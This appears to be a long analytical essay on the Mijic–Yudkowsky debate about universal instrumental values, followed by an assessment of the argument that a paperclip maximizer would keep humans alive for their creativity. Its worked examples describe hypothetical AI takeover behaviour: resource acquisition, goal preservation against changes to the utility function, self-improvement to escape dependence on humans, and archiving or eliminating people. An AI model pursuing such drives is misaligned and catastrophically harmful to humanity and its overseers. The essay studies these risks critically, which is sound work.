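Yudkowsky first objected to the word "universal", which is too strong, as his example of the green button showed. This matters little to a forecaster, because a tendency found in most minds is still worth knowing about. It is more damaging to Mijic, who wanted a list free of arbitrary choices. To say what most minds would do, someone has to decide how much each possible mind counts and how to divide actions into kinds. More minds would agree on "travel" than on "drive a car", and more on "drive a car" than on "drive a red car". Yudkowsky was willing to assume that these choices had been made. But anyone who rejects Frankena's list because a human chose it has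 the same reason to object to the weighting, which humans would also choose.

The next objection is that a means has no point without an end. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the shopper's keys lost their point once the chocolate was gone. Driving is useful for getting chocolate, going to dinner parties, and buying and manufacturing more cars, and every intelligent agent will find it useful to travel. Someone who followed Mijic's rule would therefore make travel a terminal value and drive around with nowhere to go, and an AI that followed it would fly starships without a destination.

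One commenter argued that driving is worthwhile for its own sake until it gets boring, because people are curious and like learning to do things. The commenter added that driving amplifies whatever the driver does, so it is good if the driver does more good than harm. The first point may well be true of humans, but it depends on human curiosity, not on how many agents travel. With the second point, the commenter concedes Yudkowsky's objection, because it makes the value of driving depend on what the driver uses it for.

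A better defence is that natural selection has already turned some means into ends, as Mijic recommended doing. Another commenter observed that food, sexual pleasure, good health and social status are terminal values for us, but were originally only means from the standpoint of natural selection, which produced our instincts. If it was reasonable for those means to become ends, it may be reasonable for others too. But an animal that enjoys eating never had a different terminal value that it decided to give up, and our reason for valuing health now is not that it once helped our ancestors to reproduce. The history therefore shows that means can become ends, but gives an agent that already has ends no reason to replace them.

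Yudkowsky also accused Mijic of double-counting expected utilities. To illustrate, suppose getting chocolate has utility 10 for the shopper in the earlier example. Driving to the supermarket gives a 0.8 chance of success, because the shelves may be empty, and ordering a chocolate pizza gives a 0.9 chance.

EU(drive) = 10 × 0.8 = 8

EU(order) = 10 × 0.9 = 9

The shopper orders the pizza. Now suppose they read Mijic, decide that travel is good in itself because so many agents need it, and give the drive a utility of 3 as well.

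EU(drive) = 10 × 0.8 + 3 = 11

They now drive to the supermarket and have a lower chance of getting any chocolate. The original 8 already included the drive's full value as a way of getting chocolate, so the additional 3 counts its usefulness a second time. Adding the 3 because driving is useful is a mistake, though it would be fine to add it if the shopper simply liked driving. Someone who ignores Yudkowsky's 2001 warning about convergent subgoals makes this mistake.

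Finally, Yudkowsky asked why Mijic's list included "creativity" but not "drive a car". He suspected that Mijic had no procedure written down beforehand for deciding what qualified, and would look for reasons to exclude driving because the idea caused some discomfort that creativity did not. Yudkowsky called this anthropomorphic optimism, the error of expecting a non-human process to choose what humans would like.

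This is a complaint about how Mijic used his rule. He could have answered it by using the rule more consistently, but then the list would include travel and perhaps destroying all other agents. Few people would want to call such a list morality. If he instead removed the items that seemed wrong, he would be selecting by human taste, which is the defect he saw in Frankena's list.

### Who would be persuaded?

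Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to Mijic's reason for adopting the shared means at all. He granted that the proposal was objective in one sense, because once we fix how to weight minds and which kinds of action to count, "How many agents do X?" has the same answer no matter who asks. But the same is true of many other questions, such as "How much health is there in this region?", once we define health precisely. The items on Frankena's list can therefore be as objective as Mijic's.

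To show what Mijic was overlooking, Yudkowsky used the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size, which turns out to be any prime number. A Pebblesorter who wants a heap of 91 will change its mind if another points out that 91 is 13 × 7. Whether 91 is prime has the same answer always and everywhere, so the Pebblesorter might well think it was being perfectly objective, but a human watching would ask why anyone should care whether the heap is prime.

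Yudkowsky thought Mijic would have asked why anyone should care whether an instrumental value is universal, had it occurred to him. Instead, Mijic investigated the answer to his own question and took the question for granted. Yudkowsky called the unexamined part a framework, and argued that people have one whenever they change their morals in response to an argument. People who say that the correct morality is obviously whatever helps us survive also have one.

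The observation that many agents do X persuades only an agent that already cares about universality. A paperclip maximizer does not care about it, so it could agree that most agents find travel useful without seeing a reason to change its utility function. Mijic's argument therefore would not persuade the agents whose behaviour it uses as evidence.

Yudkowsky suggested that universality appeals to humans because we evolved to think that a valid argument should persuade anyone. Without rejecting this instinct, he argued that someone who lets it influence their morals has no obvious ground for excluding other evolved instincts, such as caring about happiness or health. This seems the strongest of his objections, because it would still apply if Mijic had a perfect procedure for making the list.

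### Mijic's replies

Mijic at first thought that Yudkowsky was using an impossible standard. He took Yudkowsky's argument to be that a moral theory is objectively right only if every Turing machine (an abstract computer, here standing for any possible mind) would agree with it. Since there is a Turing machine that always outputs "I disagree", the argument went, no moral theory is objectively right. Mijic rejected the requirement that every machine agree. He thought that other criteria, "rooted in reality itself", might pick out some systems of value as special even if not every mind could be persuaded of them, and he suggested calling these systems "objectively canonical" instead of objectively right.

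Two other commenters made similar points. One compared morality with arithmetic, saying that 2 + 2 = 4 applies to doorknobs even though nobody can convince a doorknob of it, and that a broken calculator does not disprove mathematics. The other said that disagreement among possible minds was irrelevant to what is right. A third commenter replied that Mijic himself had made the behaviour of minds relevant, and that Yudkowsky was only answering him in those terms.

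The third commenter was right about Mijic's theory. Mijic proposed to find out what is good by asking what many agents would do, whereas nobody establishes that 2 + 2 = 4 by counting the agents who believe it. Yudkowsky also didn't need the definition that Mijic attributed to him. He had already allowed that a question can have one correct answer even if some minds don't care about it. He wanted to know why we should care about this particular question, and Mijic didn't explain that by calling the answer "canonical".

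Another participant tried to repair the theory by defining "moral" as whatever a large majority of the agents who accept this definition consider moral. Agents who accepted it could no longer agree to disagree. But the participant immediately noticed that they might all settle on torture, each believing it moral because the others did. Mijic's version avoids this circularity as long as it counts means to ends that the agents have for other reasons. However, if every agent adopted the proposal and replaced its old terminal values with the shared means, the theory would fail because no independent ends would be left for anything to be a means to.

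In his other reply, Mijic said it would be "far too dangerous" to use any new philosophical idea to write the goals of an AI that could improve itself, and that designers should concentrate on the values people already have. As an example, he mentioned the plan in Yudkowsky (2004). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* had proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. This reply answered the commenters who feared that Mijic wanted to build a machine that would destroy us, but it did not change the moral argument.

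It also raised a difficulty for Yudkowsky. A later reader asked why an AI should consult all of humanity if a goal can be right even when most minds reject it. If humans share every right goal, one person's considered wishes would be enough, and if they don't, the rest of humanity may overrule some right goals. Someone answered that the AI would drop a goal only when it conflicted with goals that had more weight, so a person who wanted a candy bar would still get one. The reader accepted this but pointed out that a right goal might still lose to a wrong one with more weight. The worry is reasonable, but a designer could consult everyone to guard against their own mistakes without believing that agreement makes a goal right, as Mijic's proposal required.

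### What Mijic gave up

After what he described as a long time thinking about the criticism, Mijic wrote that it was "largely correct". He now accepted that finding a universal system of values compelling is itself a preference, which one can reject like any other. He called the concept of objective morality nonsense. He thought objectively canonical values could probably be rescued, "but quite frankly, who cares?" Hollerith apparently still considered such values important.

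He thought the exercise had been worthwhile because in it he had stated precisely a theme common in transhumanist writing, which he called "techno-worship", so Yudkowsky's objections to his theory also applied to the theme. The claim is fair, because the starship example counts against admiring growth in power, speed or knowledge without asking what it is for, whether or not the admirer has heard of universal instrumental values.

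The wish for objectivity behind the proposal has also lasted. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a much later LessWrong post, discusses a 2024 work by Bostrom in which an aligned AI need not be limited to preserving human values. The post considers digital minds that might have large-scale preferences about how the world should be ordered. Humans may need to frustrate those preferences to protect their own interests, and the post suggests it would help to have "a more objective justification for doing so". Mijic wanted objectivity for other reasons, but a justification of this kind would face the question Yudkowsky asked him, namely why the minds that lose by it should care.

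Mijic's concession also left in place his factual claim that most agents need certain things. He withdrew the claim that people ought to want those things, but none of the objections he accepted gave him a reason to withdraw the factual claim.

### What is right and what an AI will do

Writers in the debate often used the same name for the moral claim that people ought to value resources for their own sake and the prediction that a capable AI will try to get resources. This made it easy to think that refuting the moral claim also refuted the prediction.

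A paperclip maximizer will not come to value travel for its own sake if it learns that most agents find travel useful, but it will travel to the next planet if there is iron there. Omohundro (2008) says that his chess robot's harmful behaviour would come from "the intrinsic nature of goal driven systems", without anyone programming it in. The behaviour would not depend on anyone's approval either. The robot's subgoals still serve a purpose, since they help it win games.

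Confusion persisted on LessWrong, where one post grouped Mijic's values, goal system zero and Omohundro's drives together as theories that self-improving AIs would converge on a single ethical system. Readers objected that Omohundro was describing what AIs will do, while Mijic and Hollerith were making rival proposals about what to value. The post justified ignoring this difference by comparing ethical systems only by the choices they lead to. On that basis, if a means is useful in every situation an AI expects to meet, an AI that wants it for its own sake will make the same choices as one that wants it for something else, so the AI might as well make it a terminal value.

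Valuing a resource as a means and valuing it as an end lead to the same behavior only until it is time to use the resource. While collecting energy is the best step towards paperclips, a paperclip maximizer and an agent that wants only energy will both build collectors. Eventually the maximizer will spend its energy on making paperclips, and the other agent will keep it. Making energy its only terminal value would therefore lead to fewer paperclips, so by its present goal the maximizer should refuse the change. For the same reason, goal preservation is a common subgoal.

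The difference may come too late to matter to humans, who need energy and matter during the stage when both agents are collecting them. The developer of one AI project, answering questions from LessWrong readers, denied that one could attach the goal of making paperclips to a superintelligence. He expected it to put any such compulsion on hold while it developed new technology for fabrication, mining and space travel. A true paperclip maximizer might also spend a long time doing that. Observers could not tell from its mining whether it wanted paperclips or had come to value technology for its own sake.

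An AI might also change its terminal values for reasons unrelated to Mijic's. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an artificial general intelligence might have an instrumental reason to alter its utility function, because doing so could make it better at cooperating and bargaining. A LessWrong commenter had similarly suggested that as an agent joins a coalition and gives more weight to its partners' goals, it might adopt power as a terminal value, since power helps with any of them. In both cases the agent would change because doing so served its present goals or those of its partners, regardless of how many other agents had the same subgoal.

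The two claims are also independent in the other direction. If AI systems turned out not to seek resources, that would be evidence against Omohundro's claim, but it would not make gathering resources wrong.

Creativity belongs on both sides of this division. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to doubt that it is valuable *because* most agents would want it, and he may have been right that Mijic listed it only because humans admire it. But a paperclip maximizer would still need new ideas, since it would have to design factories and spacecraft that nobody has built, and a better design could mean many more paperclips. If the best available source of such designs were humans, it would have a reason to preserve them, even if it placed no value on creativity itself.

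## The argument that humans would be kept for their creativity

Roko Mijic listed creativity among his universal instrumental values, but he does not seem to have argued that it would protect anyone. No one else in the debates of 2008 to 2011 appears to have written out the whole argument that a paperclip maximizer would keep humans alive for their ideas. In *Wanted*, Kaj Sotala, who was compiling a survey of responses to the risks of advanced AI, asked LessWrong readers for sources claiming that AIs will always need something humans have. He was certain he had heard the claim more often than he could find it in print, and he described that part of his survey as still "pretty empty".

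The replies did not fill this gap. One commenter remembered people objecting that machines can't be "truly creative", but said they usually meant this as an argument that human-level AI is impossible. Another said much the same about the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that human minds can do something in mathematics that no machine can. This commenter wrote that even if Lucas was right, it would hardly give an AI a reason to keep humans around. He imagined a machine that kills everyone and regrets it a century later, when it needs to prove its Gödel sentence (a true statement that a given formal system cannot prove).

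As these commenters noticed, if no machine can be creative, there may never be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, in which case humans won't need protection from one. The argument for keeping humans applies only to an AI that is powerful enough to decide what happens to humanity but still lacks ideas that people could give it.

### The argument in four steps

The following version is a reconstruction.

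1. New ideas increase the number of paperclips the AI can expect to make.
2. Humans produce new ideas.
3. The AI cannot get those ideas as cheaply from any other source.
4. Therefore the AI keeps humans alive.

The first premise is true of any maximizer with something left to learn, but it might not stay true forever. Once the AI has found the design that uses the fewest atoms per paperclip, it has no use for further ideas about the shape of the wire. Ideas about energy, or about defending paperclips against aliens, would probably stay useful for longer.

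Few people would dispute the second premise, but it does not specify how many humans produce useful ideas or what conditions they need to produce them.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. "Cheaply" has to cover everything the AI gives up by keeping humans, including the land and energy they use and the effort of guarding against them. That effort could be large, because inventive people with some freedom are the most likely to find a way to switch the AI off or build a rival to it.

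The conclusion also does not follow from the third premise, because humans could be the most efficient source of certain ideas and still use more resources than those ideas are worth. The argument also needs the premise that the ideas would bring in more paperclips than the AI could make with the resources humans use.

Some people are hopeful about paperclip-making AIs because of a looser argument. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Arun grants that such an AI might acquire the resources humans need and resist being switched off, but suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". It might well be rich in science and engineering, but whether it included any humans would depend on whether humans or machines did that work.

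### Some paperclips and the most paperclips

The main criticism of this argument is in Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*. The article argues that for any policy that is good for humans and produces some paperclips, there will generally be another that is bad for humans and produces more. A paperclip-maximizing AI would keep searching until it found the second policy, because it isn't looking for reasons to do what humans would like.

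The mistake is easy to make because π₁ really does produce paperclips. Let N(π) be the number of paperclips the AI expects from policy π. Someone who shows that human inventors would improve its factories has shown

N(keep humans) > N(have no inventors at all)

but a maximizer chooses a policy only if

N(keep humans) ≥ N(π) for every policy π that it considers

The second condition is much harder to meet, and it is the one that the $20,000 plane ticket failed.

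One of Arbital's two examples closely resembles the creativity argument. An optimist tells Clippy that humans have a vast amount of varied life experience, and that it should let them accumulate more in case this leads to good suggestions. The optimist's proposal is π₁. In π₂, Clippy takes all human brains apart and archives the information in them. It then simulates a much larger variety of agents in a much larger variety of circumstances, chosen for what it can learn from them about making paperclips.

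This alternative provides everything that made humans seem useful. The archive preserves the experience people already have, and the simulated agents supply more new experience than living people would. The AI can also put simulated agents in whatever situations it needs to learn about, whereas living people spend most of their time on things that have nothing to do with paperclips.

Arbital assumes that the AI can read the useful information out of a brain and that running simulated agents takes fewer resources than feeding people. Both assumptions seem likely to hold for a machine that can turn galaxies into paperclips, but they may not hold in that machine's first years. Arbital also says only that a better π₂ "generally" exists. It doesn't prove that one always does, and it couldn't, because the best policy for some agent in some situation may happen to be good for humans. Arbital claims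 that this would be a coincidence, so anyone who predicts it needs a reason.

Such coincidences do occur between species. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of humans and bees. Humans could wipe out bees, which are sometimes a nuisance or worse. But bees pollinate crops, so people keep them alive and protect them from other threats, purely out of self-interest. A much stronger species can therefore have good reason to preserve a weaker one, though in this case the reason depends on people not yet having found another pollinator that does the job as cheaply.

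One of Arbital's mental exercises for people tempted by nice policies is to forget about persuading a mind and imagine a time machine that emits whatever electromagnetic pulses lead to the most paperclips in the future. Nobody can plead with this device, so the only question is which pulses it would emit. This is a good test for the creativity argument, which is correct if the pulses that lead to the most paperclips leave human inventors alive, and wrong if they don't, however ingenious humans are.

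Another exercise is less convincing. The reader imagines the largest number of paperclips an agent could get by simply converting every galaxy within reach, and then asks how a nice policy could yield more. But that number isn't fixed, because it depends on how many galaxies the AI's probes can reach and how many paperclips its factories can make from each. If human ideas improved the probes or the factories, keeping humans could lead to more paperclips than converting everything without their help.

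### A worked example

A made-up example shows what has to be true for the AI to keep humans. Suppose it has 1,000 units of resources, and each unit can make one tonne of paperclips. It can also use units for research, which makes the remaining units more productive. Keeping humans takes one unit, and their ideas raise output by 0.2 per cent. One unit used for artificial researchers raises output by 0.5 per cent, and a second brings their total gain to 0.8 per cent. The gains from humans and artificial researchers add together.

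| What the AI spends on research | Units left for paperclips | Gain from ideas | Output in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | none | 1,000.0 |
| One unit on humans | 999 | 0.2% | 1,001.0 |
| One unit on artificial researchers | 999 | 0.5% | 1,004.0 |
| One unit on each | 998 | 0.7% | 1,005.0 |
| Two units on artificial researchers | 998 | 0.8% | 1,006.0 |

The first two rows show that keeping humans gives the AI a net gain of one tonne, but the next row shows that artificial researchers are a better use of the same unit. A defender can correctly reply that the AI could use both, and that together they produce more than artificial researchers alone (1,005.0 compared with 1,004.0). But an AI that has already spent one unit on artificial researchers can get 1,006.0 by spending the next unit on more of them, so it doesn't keep humans even though they are useful throughout the example.

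The AI's choice therefore depends on the marginal return, the extra output from the next unit it spends. A second unit spent on artificial researchers adds 0.3 per cent, while a unit spent on humans would add 0.2 per cent, so the AI chooses the researchers. It would choose humans if spending the next unit on them added more output than any other use, including making one more tonne of paperclips. In this example, an improvement must raise output by slightly more than 0.1 per cent to be worth a unit.

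The table stops at two units, but humans do better if it continues. Suppose a third unit of artificial researchers would add only another 0.15 per cent. The AI would then have 997 units left for paperclips.

Third unit on artificial researchers: 997 × 1.0095 = 1,006.5

Third unit on humans: 997 × 1.0100 = 1,007.0

The AI now keeps humans because the returns from the alternative have fallen below what humans offer, even though humans are no cleverer than before. Omohundro's resource balance principle leads to the same conclusion.

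This result depends heavily on assuming that the gains add. If artificial researchers would have most of the ideas humans would, human ideas add less as the number of artificial researchers grows. Suppose that, after two units of artificial researchers, humans would contribute only another 0.05 per cent. Spending the third unit on humans gives 997 × 1.0085 = 1,005.5 tonnes, which is less than the 1,006.0 tonnes the AI would make by stopping at two units.

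Having more resources doesn't settle the matter either. An AI with access to many galaxies could keep humans using a minute share of its resources, but it could also use that share for artificial researchers or paperclip factories. Humans must still be compared with the best other use of what they consume. An AI with such vast resources will already have devoted a great deal to artificial researchers, so adding more will contribute little. Humans could then be the better use, provided that they have ideas which all those researchers would miss.

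### Do humans have ideas that machines would miss?

The best defence of the creativity argument is that human ideas may differ in kind from those an AI could get elsewhere. Human minds were shaped by a particular evolutionary history, and by bodies and cultures that an artificial mind would lack. Perhaps people notice things for reasons no designer would think to build in. If so, the AI could not replace them with artificial researchers, however many it made.

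*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that even if a diversity of perspectives would help a superintelligence, humans are not the best way to produce that diversity. The AI could design artificial minds, which could be far more diverse than humans and would need much less energy. All humans have roughly the same kind of brain, so the differences between them cover only a small part of the ways a mind could work.

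The supplement also cites chess, where an AI paired with a human plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. It adds that doctors who combine their knowledge with an AI's often diagnose patients less well than the AI alone. These cases show that even a skilled human partner can make an AI perform worse. They are weaker evidence about invention, because chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, while a useful new idea may come from asking a question that nobody has thought of. The AI could also collect human suggestions and ignore the bad ones, which is different from letting a human overrule its moves. Sorting the suggestions would take effort, but a fast machine could do it quickly.

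*AI Needs Us?*, an essay that defends the value of humans as data, argues that simulating humans is no substitute for keeping them, because humans and their societies are probably "ridiculously complex". An AI might have to build a simulation on the scale of reality to reproduce what they do. If this is correct, to learn what humanity would have invented by the year 3000, the AI would have to either let people live until then or use at least as many resources to simulate them.

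But a paperclip maximizer does not need to know what humanity would have invented. It needs ideas that lead to more paperclips, whoever has them. Aircraft designers got people across the Atlantic without copying how a seagull flies, although a seagull's muscles and feathers are more complicated than anything in an early aeroplane. Humans are hard to copy because they are complex, but a defender of the argument must also show that a copy would contain something useful to the maximizer. Much of what people create, such as poems and jokes, would probably not help it make paperclips.

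Nobody can rule out that humans have some rare and useful ability of this kind. It would be the most secure reason for an AI to keep them, and it would protect them for as long as the AI failed to reproduce it, which might be a very long time. However, the AI would have every reason to look for a substitute, because it would need the ability rather than the people who have it. A reader of *Wanted* illustrated this with a joke about a best case in which humans have souls that work as oracles for arithmetic, giving them an intuitive sense of which mathematical statements are true. They survive in "truth farms", where they spend most of their lives judging such statements, until the machines work out how to isolate the soul.

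### AIs that are not yet very creative

An easier claim to defend is that the first AI with dangerous goals may be less inventive than people in some respects. It could be very good at planning and running factories but still rely on human scientists for new theories. While it did, humans would offer the best marginal return on at least some kinds of research, and the creativity argument would be sound.

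Keeping people for their creativity would also protect many of the people they rely on. A physicist depends on farmers and electricians, on the teachers who trained her, and on colleagues who find her mistakes. An AI that wanted her next theory would have a reason to leave most of the society she depends on running. It would also have a reason not to interfere much with people's freedom, since frightened scientists might stop publishing or start working on ways to disable it.

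Human creativity would protect people only until the AI could match it, and Omohundro's argument implies that the AI would try to. Like the chess robot, an AI that depended on human physicists would gain in the long run by improving its own abilities, and it would then no longer have to account for what the physicists might do. A LessWrong commenter argued in another exchange that a paperclip maker with a head start would improve itself until cooperating with humans had no instrumental value.

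Nobody knows how long that would take. Some published estimates are about physical work, not ideas. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker guesses that going from a first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable ones would take 10 to 20 years. Creativity may follow a quite different schedule, because an AI that had learned to do original research could be copied as software instead of being built in factories. Humans might therefore be useful as workers for years after they had stopped being useful as inventors.

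Horses are a discouraging precedent for humans. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* notes that some horses survived the arrival of engines because they were still useful, and others because their owners loved them. It predicts that fewer horses will be useful as technology provides more substitutes, and that fewer humans will be useful to an AI as its options expand. A paperclip maximizer places no terminal value on humans, so it would not keep any of them out of love.

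### Keeping options open

The AI might also be unsure whether humans will be useful. Killing them all is hard to undo, so an agent that expects to learn more may prefer to wait. This defence has the advantage that it applies even if humans have no special ability, as long as the AI can't yet rule one out.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that humans have some insight it cannot reproduce, which would raise output by 5 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance that they would add nothing. As before, they cost one unit out of 1,000. If the AI had to decide immediately whether to keep them for the whole of its project, it would expect

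999 × (1 + 0.01 × 0.05) = 999.5 tonnes

with humans and 1,000 tonnes without them, so it would not keep them. Now suppose that it can find out which is true by observing humans for the first 1 per cent of the project. If they turn out to be useless, the trial has cost only 0.01 tonnes, and if they turn out to have the insight, the AI keeps them and makes 999 × 1.05 = 1,048.95 tonnes. Its expected output is then

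0.99 × 999.99 + 0.01 × 1,048.95 = 1,000.5 tonnes

The AI therefore runs the trial. Because it is uncertain, it has a reason to spare humans that it would not have if it had to choose at the start. But in 99 cases out of 100 it will get rid of them when the trial is over. An agent keeps an option open because it expects to learn whether the option is worth using, and once it has learned this, it has no more reason to wait.

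The harder the question is to answer, the longer the trial lasts. If humans might have a great idea only once in ten thousand years, the AI could not easily tell whether they were useless or just unlucky. A defender of the argument could therefore hope for a very long trial. But a longer trial uses more resources, and an ability that produces results so rarely has to be extremely valuable to be worth waiting for.

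The AI might also find a way to keep the option using fewer resources. One commenter on *Wanted* thought that storing much of humanity, or at least detailed scans and blueprints, would take only a small share of the Solar System's resources. If the AI could later rebuild people from such records, it would keep nearly all of the option's value without keeping anyone alive in the meantime. If it doubted that it could, it would have a reason to keep some living people too.

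### How many people, and on what terms?

The AI could select which humans to keep. The example assumed that it had to keep everyone, which required one unit and yielded 0.2 per cent, or no one. Suppose instead that a tenth of humanity would require a tenth of a unit and produce three quarters of the useful ideas, and that there are no artificial researchers.

Everyone: 999 × 1.0020 = 1,001.0

The most useful tenth: 999.9 × 1.0015 = 1,001.4

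The AI makes more paperclips if it keeps only the tenth. Keeping the other nine tenths would use 0.9 units and bring in about half a tonne. A defender can answer that nobody knows in advance who will have the important idea, and that inventors need a large society around them. Both points would raise the number of people worth keeping, but the same calculation applies to every additional group, and it would be surprising if every group turned out to be worth keeping. The AI might keep very young children as future inventors, but there are many old and ill people it would not keep.

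The argument also doesn't show that humans would have much freedom. If people have better ideas when they are healthy, unafraid and able to follow their interests, the AI would provide those conditions, but only until more freedom stopped producing more paperclips. It might let people choose their research problems, but it probably wouldn't let them emigrate to a planet it wanted for its iron, and it almost certainly wouldn't let them build another AI.

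*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar point about an imaginary AI that keeps humans because it loves symmetry. It argues that there is "no real chance" such an AI would also keep them healthy, happy and free, since each would be a further coincidence. It compares humans to cows, which people keep for milk and meat but would keep far fewer of if they had better ways of rearranging atoms.

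That is too strong as a claim about creativity. Health, and perhaps some happiness, probably help people think, so they are not independent coincidences here, as they are in the case of symmetry. But the comparison with cows is right that the keeper decides how the kept are treated. A farmer who learns that cows give more milk when they hear music will play it to them, and will stop if a later study finds that it makes no difference. Another commenter on *Wanted* made the general point that needing humans "is not equivalent to a good outcome".

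### Anthropomorphic optimism

People may find the creativity argument attractive despite its obvious gap because of anthropomorphic optimism, which Yudkowsky suspected when he saw creativity on Mijic's list. He had introduced the idea eighteen days earlier, on 4 August 2008, in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He explained it with a mistake from a past dispute in biology about whether animals hold back from breeding for the good of their group.

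Before 1966, some biologists believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid overpopulating their habitat and using up their prey. They thought natural selection would favour groups that showed this restraint. But selection also acts within each group, where animals that don't hold back benefit from the restraint just as much and leave more descendants. Suppose foxes with a tendency to hold back raise two cubs each, other foxes raise four, and all the cubs live to breed. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the restrained foxes will make up a third of the next generation, a fifth of the one after it and a ninth of the one after that.

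Groups can in principle overcome this, but only in narrow conditions. In an earlier essay, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky describes a model in which selfish and altruistic animals coexist in groups of 25. If the groups are twice as large, or if altruism reduces the altruist's fitness by 6 per cent, selfishness takes over completely. If the reduction is above 10 per cent, group selection works only in groups of about five. A fox that gave up half its cubs would lose far more than 10 per cent.

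The biologist Michael J. Wade later created suitable conditions in the laboratory by repeatedly selecting populations of flour beetles with few adults. The beetles did evolve smaller adult populations, but the adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of holding back from breeding.

A reader objected that this experiment supports group selection, because Wade selected for small groups and got them. Another replied that Yudkowsky accepts that group selection can happen, and was criticizing the expectation that it would produce something humans admire. The second reader seems right, because restraint and cannibalism both keep a population small, and the biologists had thought only of restraint.

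Yudkowsky's explanation in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Read the Sequences) is that the human brain searches for solutions that humans would rank highly. Someone whose tribe is short of food might propose that each couple stop at one child. It would not occur to them that everyone could have as many children as possible and then eat each other's daughters. The brain saves time by never generating such options. But an option's rank depends on who or what is choosing, and natural selection does not rule out cannibalism. Someone who predicts what selection will do by comparing only the options that come to mind will therefore never consider the correct one.

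The creativity argument may have begun in the same way. Someone who wonders how an AI could get new ideas thinks of keeping inventive people and listening to them, because a sensible human ruler would do that. They don't think of taking those people's brains apart and archiving the contents. Once a critic mentions this option, people may look for flaws in it. Arbital compares this to an employee who asks for a raise for the good of the company. If the boss suggests that computer equipment might do the company more good, the employee quickly becomes convinced that computer equipment is overrated.

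Yudkowsky traces the habit to politics. Our ancestors did better if they could persuade the tribe that its interests required what they wanted, and people argue more persuasively for things they honestly believe. He thinks we therefore evolved to believe sincerely that other people's goals imply doing things our way. The habit makes some sense among humans, who can be moved by arguments, but not with natural selection or a time machine that emits pulses, since neither has any part that could respond to an argument.

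Some of his readers doubted this explanation. One was sceptical that honest believers are usually more persuasive. Another said that research on deception had largely refuted the idea. This reader argued that most people detect lies at about the rate of chance, so a liar is unlikely to be caught and gains little by deceiving himself first. A third, J Thomas, applied the same criticism to Yudkowsky. Humans short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours instead of restricting their own breeding, and Thomas thought that Yudkowsky had expected better of people because he was a good man. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that the cruel solution had not occurred to the biologists and would not occur to his readers.

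These objections apply more to the explanation of the bias's origin than to the evidence that it exists, since the biologists expected restraint and were wrong.

### What a diagnosis of bias can do

Correctly identifying people's motives for believing an argument does not refute it. Their desire to live may make them believe that keeping humans leads to the most paperclips, but the belief may still be true. Yudkowsky came close to ignoring this when he told a worried reader that vague optimistic arguments from "meddling dabblers" about how friendly their AI designs would be could all be "tossed out the window". It may be reasonable to ignore such arguments when there isn't time to examine them, but doing so doesn't show that their conclusions are false.

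Yudkowsky reports that biologists gave up the belief that predators restrain their breeding partly because mathematical models made it implausible, but mainly because observation showed that predators didn't do so. Pointing out that the biologists had hoped for a kinder world did not settle the question. There are no paperclip maximizers to observe, so the creativity argument has to be judged by comparing humans with other sources of ideas.

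A later argument on LessWrong shows how unproductive the charge can be without that comparison. Tim Tyler had argued that a paperclip maximizer would preserve some humans as a record of its history. One critic wrote that his comment had "anthropomorphic optimism written all over it", and another complained that he was looking for reasons to preserve what humans value instead of putting himself in the AI's place. Tyler answered that optimism had nothing to do with it, because many kinds of agent would keep records to help them predict the future. This was a proper reply because it gave a reason based on the AI's goal, but it didn't establish whether keeping humans was the best way to have the records. The discussion soon turned to whether Tyler was a crank.

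The same bias could work in the opposite direction. Someone who has spent years thinking about dangerous AI may find it easy to invent policies that kill everyone and may overlook problems with them, such as how much information a brain archive would lose. The claim that a superintelligence would find something better also needs some reason to expect that something better exists. In this case, the reason is that nobody designed humans to have ideas about paperclips, and it would be remarkable if no designed system could make better use of the same energy and matter for that purpose. This makes the third premise improbable, though not impossible, for a very advanced AI.

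Mijic read the 2008 post when it appeared and wrote that he was reassessing his views very carefully to avoid rationalizing things he had already decided were valuable. He asked whether there was a good way to overcome a bias that one is acutely aware of. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* recommends first asking what the AI wants and how it could get more of it using few resources, and only then checking whether the answer includes humans. For creativity, this means working out how an efficient agent would search for new ideas if it had never heard of human inventors.

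## Whether an efficient search for new ideas resembles human creativity

An agent would look for new ideas, at least at first, even if it knew nothing about human inventors. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) named creativity as the last of his four drives, after efficiency, self-preservation and acquisition. He defined it as the search for new subgoals that raise the agent's expected utility. He feared that the other three drives might produce an agent that behaves like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath", but he thought creativity "pushes in a much more human direction". He said that even music, love and poetry could arise in this way, though they don't seem economically productive.

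Omohundro makes a more modest claim in the abstract of his paper on the same subject, where he expects the creativity drive to lead to new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes. A paperclip maximizer could use all of these, but it has no obvious reason to write poems.

If Omohundro was right about poetry, people would have a different reason to hope that a goal-directed AI would preserve them. Any capable agent might be curious, inventive and easily bored, so it might see some point in having other inventive minds around. This depends on whether an efficient search for ideas has much in common with human creativity.

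### The human dislike of repetition

In January 2009, Yudkowsky argued in *In Praise of Boredom* that an efficient search for new ideas has little in common with human creativity. He ranked boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities it would be worst for the future to lose. People get bored with only some kinds of repetition. They breathe for decades without tiring of it, but they would hate to play the same level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the pixels changed shade slightly with each game.

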